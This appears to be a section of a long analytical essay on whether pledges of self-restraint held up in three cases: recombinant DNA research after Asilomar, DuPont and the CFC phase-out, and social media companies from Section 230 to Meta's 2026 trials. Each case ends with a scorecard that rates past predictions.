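Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about it in a local newspaper in June 1976 and called public hearings. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also asked why anyone would do recombinant DNA experiments in a crowded city rather than in an isolated laboratory.

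The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, did not lift it until early 1977, and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders. The board decided the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The city then banned P4 research and set up its own committee to oversee the rest. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to his provost that the city had forbidden research the NIH permitted: "We need to be cloning now."

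Members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research by March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but none became law. Cook-Deegan recalls in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that people at the time considered legislation inevitable and argued only about what it would say.

The local rules lasted longer, even though Cambridge neglected them. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its ordinance, and by 1979 its oversight committee was falling apart. The biotechnology firm Biogen, which wanted to open a laboratory near Harvard and MIT, helped revive the rules in 1980 and 1981. It accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted a yearly permit review that could have shut down an expensive plant. Neighboring cities had fewer rules, but their residents might demand a ban at any time. A rival firm had already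 abandoned a site in Somerville after 200 residents attended a meeting about it.

Vellucci voted against the new ordinance, but the prospect of jobs and taxes changed his mind. The head of the rival firm recalled that in 1982 Vellucci promised to "roast" him at a public hearing, then added, "don't worry I want you here." By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules.

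### How well scientists kept the rules

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 moratorium as "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Nobody was responsible for checking, so an unreported violation is possible. But scientists do experiments like these to publish them, and publication would have revealed the violation.

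Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of the NIH guidelines that followed. The first was at UCSF, where several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH's committee approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and started using the plasmid. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

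According to Yi, the laboratory learned on February 4 that the plasmid was uncertified, but kept working with the clones until early March and showed that one contained the rat insulin gene. (Cook-Deegan gives both February 4 and March 1 as the date the laboratory found out.) Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19 and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In May his superiors announced their success without mentioning the breach, which became public only when *Science* reported it in September. The NIH certified the original plasmid, pBR322, in July, and it turned out to be safer than the one Ullrich had switched to. The breach therefore endangered nobody, but it shows how scientists behaved when a rule slowed them down in a race. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

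The second breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He broke both the DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects, and Cook-Deegan considers the violation of the human-subject rules much more serious. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his funding applications.

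The case of Charles Thomas of Harvard may be better evidence of how well the rules worked. He called the dangers "imaginary" and openly complained about the guidelines. After an environmental group found that a document was missing from his file, the NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout, and no one who worked in his laboratory said otherwise.

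Other scientists went to some trouble to stay within the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Walter Gilbert of Harvard did crucial experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research center. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the restriction by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. The NIH had written its rules for unknown pieces of animal and viral DNA, which an artificial gene did not contain.

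### Why the NIH loosened the rules

In September 1978 Genentech and its partners produced insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with them. Within months, in late 1978, the NIH began relaxing its guidelines. Critics could see this as caution giving way to money. There was already commercial interest in November 1974, when Stanford applied for its patent during the moratorium, with Cohen and Boyer as the named inventors. The application didn't break the promise in the Berg letter, which covered only experiments.

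The scientists who advised the NIH also wanted to do the research. Roy Curtiss, a leading scientist in the field, warned in 1976 that people might see this as a conflict of interest. Some signatories of the Berg letter had lost patience. By 1977 one of them, James Watson, was calling the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". In *Gene Implantation*, the activist group Science for the People asked for the work to proceed slowly for five or ten years, arguing that the benefits would be worth just as much if they came a little later.

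The other explanation is that the NIH loosened the rules because of new evidence. The participants at Asilomar had said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as they learned more, so loosening the rules did not in itself break a promise. Biologists then discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that escaped with a natural animal gene therefore probably could not make that gene's protein.

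Researchers also tested the feared accident directly. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected. The team published the results in early 1979, after the NIH had begun loosening its rules, though the agency had probably heard them from its own scientists before then.

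The NIH seems to have loosened its rules more because of the evidence than because of commercial pressure. Genentech had already found a way to make insulin under the strict rules, so it needed weaker ones less than its academic rivals did. When Cline's experiment exposed a new danger, the NIH's committee took on more work, and from 1984 it drew up more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing to put genes into patients. However, the evidence and commercial interests both favored looser rules, so nobody can tell whether the NIH would have kept its rules strict if Rowe and Martin's mice had fallen ill. Commercial interest may well have sped up the loosening.

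### What made restraint cheap

Mertz abandoned an experiment that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, and Berg's group lost that distinction to Cohen and Boyer. But the 1974 pause lasted only seven months and covered only two kinds of experiment, so most researchers had plenty of other work. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for the experiments, and the scientists in the leading ones knew each other.

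Most of the scientists also depended on NIH funding, so anyone who cheated risked losing grants, as Cline later did. Almost nobody could yet profit from the experiments. The Asilomar statement noted that the new techniques had no practical application so far, and Boyer did not found Genentech until April 1976. By contrast, Ethyl and its partners already had a product on the market when they were asked to stop.

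Holding back also protected the scientists themselves. When Berg tested the people in his laboratory for antibodies to SV40, he found that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none was ill. The scientists also had political reasons for holding back. *Trust in Science*, an article about a proposed ban on editing inherited human genes, quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers had feared "crippling restrictions" if the matter became a public debate.

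Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. The breach at UCSF supports this, since it happened once the race for insulin had given scientists more to lose by waiting. It would therefore be risky to assume that a profession that pauses for seven months would pause for seven years.

### The fiftieth anniversary

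Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, ranked the Asilomar meeting with the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month later, as an event whose consequences are still felt. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, called Asilomar's reputation "near-mythic" and said its legacy was the model of scientists governing themselves rather than any particular rule.

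Several historians think the usual account leaves out too much. Yi argued that commercial ambitions were already shaping the field before the Asilomar meeting, while most participants knew little about the patent application. Scheffler argued that historians had focused too much on Washington and overlooked the towns around Boston, where ordinary residents had a say and companies came to prefer clear rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), by Cassata and de Chadarevian, stresses the part European biologists played in writing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

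Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, noted that the Asilomar meeting did not include Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the participants. The meeting dealt with accidents and not with weapons, so it is a seriously incomplete model for later rules on dangerous viruses.

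Some participants were also dissatisfied. Yi quotes one who complained that Asilomar "did little or nothing" about the effects of big business on universities and society. Berg was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

### Scorecard

The lag runs from June 1973, when scientists learned that spliced plasmids could multiply in bacteria, to the pause in July 1974. It would be three years if counted from Pollack's telephone call in 1971, although Berg's own laboratory stopped within months of that call.

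The Berg letter is a pledge that allowed its signers to resume work once they had either evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them, and Asilomar provided the means of containment. Ziff's prediction is rated "partly right" because most scientists took the precautions but Cline and the UCSF team did not. Sinsheimer was right that the research would spread to companies with no record of responsibility, such as Genentech and Biogen. He did not say that they would behave badly, and Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. The coalition's prediction is therefore also rated "partly right", since commercial work fell outside the federal rules but mostly complied with them.

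The prediction that legislation was inevitable gets no score, because Cook-Deegan was summarizing the mood of 1977 twenty years later and does not name anyone who made the prediction.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Ziff, October 1973 | Scientists will take full precautions | Not stated | Limiting use | About 1 year | Partly right |
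| Signatories of the Berg letter, July 1974 | They will put off two kinds of experiment until someone has evaluated or contained the hazards | Not stated | Testing before use | About 1 year | Right |
| Robert Sinsheimer, October 1976 | The research will spread beyond institutions with proven records of responsibility | "No reason to believe" otherwise | Limiting use | About 1 year | Right |
| Coalition for Responsible Genetics, 1977 | Commercial interests may undermine the NIH guidelines | "Might" (Yi's paraphrase) | Keeping rules in force | About 1 year | Partly right |

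## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. General Motors' laboratories developed both CFCs and leaded gasoline in the 1920s, and Thomas Midgley worked on both. DuPont began selling CFCs in the 1930s. In 2007 testimony, the company said they had replaced more dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy.

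In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom (Cl) loose. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), in two steps:

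Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the oxygen in the chlorine monoxide joins a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

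### DuPont's pledge

On June 30, 1975, DuPont wrote in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. This wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the environmental group Greenpeace. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a broader version from the same year, in which DuPont would also stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat to the environment. Like Kehoe's pledge of 1925, DuPont's did not specify who would judge the evidence or how quickly the company would stop.

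DuPont was also asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, to which the industry contributed $3 million to $5 million. A spokesman said businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. Greenpeace quotes DuPont's chairman as calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense" about two weeks after the advertisement. If the quotation is accurate, the company may have made its pledge without expecting to have to keep it.

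### The aerosol ban

In June 1975, after a four-month review, a task force from thirteen federal agencies recommended restricting CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a legal analysis of the task force's report, questioned whether the agencies would take even the steps it proposed. That summer the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a request to restrict aerosols because it thought the evidence was insufficient.

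Some companies and states acted early. In June 1975, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest US maker of aerosol sprays, gave up CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university timeline. Other large consumer companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

The academy confirmed the theory in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA proposed phasing out CFC aerosols the next month anyway. In December, the head of the EPA said in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Train, 1976) that ozone depletion would increase skin cancer. The ban on nonessential CFC aerosols took effect in 1978.

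The US government therefore limited the largest use of CFCs, aerosol sprays, before anyone had detected damage to the ozone layer. Aerosols were also the easiest use to give up, because spray cans work with other propellants, while refrigerators need a refrigerant. European governments rejected the American approach, and European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban.

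### How DuPont shelved its substitutes

DuPont had started looking for replacements in the mid-1970s. In 1980 it published its conclusion that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and could replace CFCs in some uses. That year the EPA proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped other producers and users set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist the proposal.

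The alliance hardly had to fight new regulation, because the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone and the Reagan administration disliked new rules. The science also seemed less alarming after the National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The decision made commercial sense, but DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if necessary, and it was now less able to do so.

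In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Atmospheric models had predicted a slow decline over decades, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural processes caused the thinning. At DuPont, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland reviewed the science in June 1986 and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level.

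In a public statement that September, DuPont still saw "no immediate hazard" in current emissions, but it supported an international limit. The company now expected the main scientific uncertainties to last for many years, possibly decades, though in 1975 it had asked for two or three years. If DuPont had kept waiting for answers, its pledge might have had no practical effect for a generation. The company also estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume within about five years, given the right incentives.

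### A treaty before the proof

US officials were divided over whether to seek a treaty. One question in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), from March 1987, was how likely it was that enough countries would sign for a treaty to take effect on schedule. In May a White House aide sent colleagues a summary of the options, *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe, 1987). American negotiators were seeking a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, but one option in the summary was to delay any action until more scientific information came in.

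On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed member countries to cutting their CFC use by about half over the next decade or so. On the same day, a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. The chemistry magazine C&EN (1988) reported that as the aircraft entered, its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide at about 500 times the normal level while ozone fell sharply. The negotiators had agreed to the cuts without this strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

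In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman refused in early March. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Steed recommended curtailing production.

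DuPont reversed itself on March 24, three weeks after the refusal and nine days after the panel's announcement. It called for "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). But the company tied its timetable to the arrival of substitutes, a condition absent from the 1975 advertisement.

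Governments then tightened the treaty. In September 1988 the EPA's administrator called for cuts beyond those agreed in Montreal, and in London in June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. AIP (1995), a science policy newsletter, reported that two Republican congressmen introduced bills in 1995 to slow or cancel the phase-out, and that a House subcommittee held a hearing on them that September. The bills failed, and US production for most uses ended on schedule.

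### What the phase-out cost

The figures DuPont's spokesman cited in 1975, $8 billion and 200,000 jobs, were the size of the businesses that used CFCs, not the losses a ban would cause. A refrigerator maker could still sell refrigerators after changing its refrigerant. The expected price of the substitutes, five to ten times that of the two main CFCs, is a better forecast of the cost.

The substitutes were expensive, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that their price was not a major obstacle. CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products containing them. To use invented figures, if the CFC in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4%. Replacing equipment that could not use the new compounds could cost more, so companies wanted to switch when they launched new models.

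Many CFC users managed without a chemical substitute. DuPont had expected electronics firms to wait for a solvent that could replace CFC-113, but they switched quickly to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Demand for the two main CFCs also fell faster than DuPont had anticipated. Maxwell and Briscoe do not calculate a total cost for the phase-out, and they wrote in 1997, before developing countries had finished theirs, but their evidence shows that the industry underestimated how easily its customers could adapt.

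Some substitutes for CFCs caused other problems. HCFCs also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases.

### Why CFCs were easier to give up than lead

DuPont said it had followed the science. The timing of its March 1988 announcement supports this, and one of its managers testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. But its larger change in policy came in 1986, when the company still saw no immediate hazard. Governments also acted before there was proof. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told a Senate committee that the case for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories" (Benedick (2005)). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions.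 Public fear of the ozone hole, which scientists could not yet explain, probably mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

Substitutes made it affordable to give up CFCs, but having them available was not enough. DuPont knew of several in 1980 but stopped working on them because nobody would pay more while CFCs were on sale. A legal limit on CFCs removed the cheaper competitor. Similarly, oil companies knew of alternatives to lead, such as alcohol blends, in the 1920s but sold leaded gasoline for another half century.

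Fewer than half a dozen large firms dominated the CFC business, which made a deal easier to negotiate, and those firms could count on earning money from substitutes. But the industry had also been concentrated in 1980, when it used its influence to resist regulation, and only a few firms controlled leaded gasoline, too.

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize DuPont's commercial interests most. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the loss of the aerosol market had left American factories with too much capacity. Their price, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep out smaller rivals and support higher prices. DuPont's later lobbying fits this explanation. In 1990 the company argued against restrictions on HCFCs, with which it hoped to meet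 up to 40% of the former demand for CFCs, but Congress restricted HCFCs anyway. In 1991 DuPont executives urged the EPA to speed up the end of CFCs.

Profit can be only part of the explanation. European producers could expect similar gains from substitutes, yet they accepted limits reluctantly and wanted room for growth. Unlike DuPont, they still had their aerosol customers and did not face the EPA. Steed and the alliance's director believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. By early 1988, a court had ordered the EPA to issue final regulations by August 1 (Climate Institute, 1988). An international treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors. The company's interests and the threat of regulation seem to have worked together, since the substitutes could become profitable only if a law took CFCs off the market.

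The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. These restrictions gave reluctant governments a reason to join, but they do not explain why the main producing countries wanted a treaty. They also did not persuade large developing countries, which argued that industrialized countries had caused the problem. At the London meeting, the richer members agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

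### Keeping the ban

The treaty required an end to CFC production in developing countries by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main compounds, CFC-11, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. The source was mainly factories in northeastern China. Emissions have fallen significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The nearly universal treaty did not prevent large-scale cheating, but air measurements exposed it even though no country had reported it, and false records could not have hidden it.

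Another weakness was the treaty's exemption for *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up as raw materials in making other products. The treaty's drafters assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that its production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found instead that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and the assumed leakage rate had been correct. The researchers estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

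The phase-out has still been a success overall. Countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans (Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026)). The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025)). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

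The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's September bulletin (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed the increase to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which traps the cold air where ozone is lost. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000, the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

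### Scorecard

The lag starts in June 1975, when the federal task force judged the threat serious enough to recommend conditional restrictions. It ends in 1978 for American aerosols and in 1989 for the first worldwide limits. For DuPont's pledge, it ends when the company stopped production in 1995, not when it announced a phase-out, because the pledge was to stop production.

DuPont's pledge is rated "right but late". By 1976 the National Academy of Sciences had confirmed the ozone loss and the risk of skin cancer, though its lower estimates in the early 1980s gave the company some excuse for waiting. Even counting from the panel's report in 1988, DuPont took more than seven years to stop. A stricter judge could call the pledge "wrong", since the law set the final date and the company waited until it had something else to sell. But DuPont committed to a full phase-out when the treaty required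 only a 50% cut, whereas Ethyl went to court to keep selling lead.

The task force's recommendation comes closest to forecasting that the government would act in time. It is rated "partly right" because regulators banned most aerosols within two years of the academy's report but left refrigerants, foams and solvents alone for another decade, by which time the ozone hole had opened. Mike Harris of the British producer ICI made a safer prediction in April 1988, after governments had signed the treaty and DuPont had reversed its position. He gave no date beyond "ultimately", so the five-year limit does not apply to his prediction. Its lag also ends in 1995, when US production stopped.

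The doubts in the Commerce Department's paper and the legal analysis get no score because they were phrased as questions. Enough countries did ratify the treaty for it to take effect in January 1989.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal task force, June 1975 | Agencies will restrict CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirms the danger | Not stated | Limiting use | About 3 years for aerosols, 14 for other uses | Partly right |
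| DuPont, June 1975 | It will stop production if reputable evidence shows a health hazard | "We are prepared to" | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 20 years | Right but late |
| Mike Harris of ICI, April 1988 | The most damaging CFCs will eventually go out of use | "Quite clear" | Stopping on evidence of harm | About 20 years | Right |

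## Social media and promises of self-regulation, 1996 to 2026

Governments ended CFC production with binding limits, but when the US Congress considered how to protect children on the internet in 1995, it relied mainly on companies and parents. Social media did not exist yet. Americans went online through services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online, which ran bulletin boards where paying subscribers could post messages.

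### Section 230 as a bet on self-regulation

Two New York court rulings had given online services a reason not to look at what their subscribers posted. One found that CompuServe was not liable for defamation because it screened nothing, while the other found that Prodigy could be liable in a $200 million case because it screened messages and advertised itself as family-friendly. Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove this penalty for screening. It would stop courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's posts or holding it liable for blocking objectionable material in good faith.

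In the House debate on August 4 (Congressional Record, 1995), Cox said he wanted the amendment to encourage online services to do "everything possible for us, the customer" to control what children saw. Joe Barton of Texas said it would help them "self-regulate themselves without penalty of law". Wyden, who had brought blocking software to the House floor, predicted that "the marketplace is going to give parents the tools they need" while federal regulators were still drafting rules. Nobody claimed the debate time set aside for opponents. Edward Markey of Massachusetts supported the amendment but wanted Congress to remain free to regulate in other ways later.

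The House adopted the Cox/Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4, according to *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), an activist alert. In February 1996 the amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The act also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down those provisions in 1997, leaving Section 230 in force.

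With Section 230, Congress bet that online services would regulate themselves, much as US regulators trusted banks to do before the 2008 financial crisis. The law let services screen their users' posts but did not require them to. A service that screened nothing had the same protection from lawsuits over those posts as one that screened carefully.

Self-regulation partly worked. The large social media companies hired thousands of moderators and removed a lot of pornography and abuse, and parents got filters and other controls. But in 2026 state governments were still negotiating with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for controls that parents could easily use.

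The lawmakers of 1995 were worried about obscenity. They did not discuss whether a service might be designed to be hard to stop using, so it would be unfair to judge them on that. They also had in mind services like Prodigy, which parents paid for and could cancel. Facebook is free to its users and earns its money from advertisers, who benefit when people spend more time on it.

### Pew's privacy forecast

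Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) contains an unusually explicit forecast. Pew and Elon University asked whether policymakers and technology companies would create a "secure, popularly accepted, and trusted privacy-rights infrastructure by 2025" that would let businesses make money from data while giving people easy ways to protect their own. Pew invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public to take part between November 2013 and January 2014. Of the 2,511 who answered this question, 55% said no and 45% said yes. Because respondents chose to take part, the split does not represent experts in general.

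Many of those who said no argued that companies profited from personal data, governments wanted it for surveillance, and most people would give it up for convenience. An engineer at Cisco compared the proposal to wanting to "eat all I want and lose weight". Kalev Leetaru of Georgetown University observed that whenever a platform weakened its privacy protections, users protested but did not leave. Others doubted that countries with different views of privacy could agree on one system. Henning Schulzrinne of Columbia University expected "continued inaction and stalemate in the United States".

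Those who said yes expected new tools to give people more bargaining power, or a backlash against the worst intrusions to force a compromise. Doc Searls of Harvard made the most specific prediction, that the system would arrive within three to five years. But some of them expected the public to accept the system only because people would get used to less privacy. Jim Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute said yes but expected many problems to remain. So fewer than 45% of respondents were predicting restraint.

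The people who said no were right. Europe came closest to such a system with its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and gave people legal rights over their data. But many Europeans experienced it as a stream of consent requests, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules on them. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2025. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% of American adults were concerned about how companies used the data they collected. The standard was also hard to meet, because the system had to be secure, trusted, popular, easy to use and good for business all at once.

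One computer scientist who expected no comprehensive solution did predict a "better-defined notion" of how to protect children, which was perceptive but too vague to score. In October 2017 Pew published another canvassing, in which 51% of 1,116 respondents expected that false information online would not become less of a problem over the next ten years and 49% expected that it would. This question is also unscored, because the ten years end in 2027 and it was mostly about the state of the internet rather than any institution's conduct.

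### Facebook's promise to the Federal Trade Commission

In November 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy. It agreed to an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting how it shared users' information and required it to run a reasonable privacy program. The order became final in August 2012. This pledge was legally binding and an outside agency could enforce it, unlike the pledges from Ethyl and DuPont.

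The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook broke the order within months. The main problem was that apps could collect information about people who had never installed them. Suppose Ann let only her friends see her posts, and her friend Ben installed a quiz app. The app could collect Ann's information through Ben unless she found a separate settings page and opted out. In May 2012 Facebook put a notice about this on its main privacy page. Four months after the order became final, it removed the notice but kept sharing the data.

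In April 2014 Facebook announced it would stop letting apps collect information about users' friends. It separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue until April 2015. According to the FTC, the sharing went on until at least June 2018. The agency also alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to data, and often decided whether to punish violations based on how much money it made from the developer.

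Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion in a settlement that the FTC's commissioners approved by three votes to two. The penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The new order may have mattered more than the money. It required a privacy review before Facebook introduced any new or changed product, and made chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements.

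Facebook paid to settle these allegations, so they never went to trial. They are still detailed enough to count heavily against the 2011 promise. Enforcement eventually changed the company's obligations, but the FTC took seven years to act on a breach that it dated to the order's first few months.

### Age limits and the trials of 2026

A 1998 US law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Most social media companies responded by setting a minimum age of 13, but for years they generally relied on users to give their real date of birth. Children could easily lie about their age, and companies had little reason to check.

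In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research on teenagers. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram had helped than thought it had made things worse. Both figures came from asking teenagers what they believed, so they cannot establish how Instagram affected them. But the research gave the company reasonable grounds to investigate further, and outsiders learned of it only through a leak.

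The company showed some restraint. Later that month it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. In 2024 it introduced teenage accounts that were private by default, and it required users under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

In November 2024 Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms. Since December 10, 2025, companies have risked fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars if they don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children off, while children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some children had several accounts and others may have opened new ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much children's use of social media fell.

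In the United States, lawsuits caused most of the change. Because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post, the plaintiffs focused on how the companies had designed their products and what they had told the public. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported two jury verdicts, reached on consecutive days in March 2026.

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The verdict led to a $375 million judgment. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered better age checks and a cap on the hours users under 17 could spend on Meta's platforms, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

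The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July. It maintained that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). But the jury did not need to find that one app was the only cause, because a substantial factor can be one of several.

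In a larger case, 29 states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing addictive features and routinely collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The suit grew out of an investigation by state attorneys general that followed the 2021 newspaper reports (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). On August 26, 2026, about a week into the trial and before the jury reached a verdict, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

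In a settlement, Meta promised daily time limits for children, stronger age checks and no push notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will assess how well the measures work. Virginia's attorney general predicted that the settlement "will put an end to these dangerous practices".

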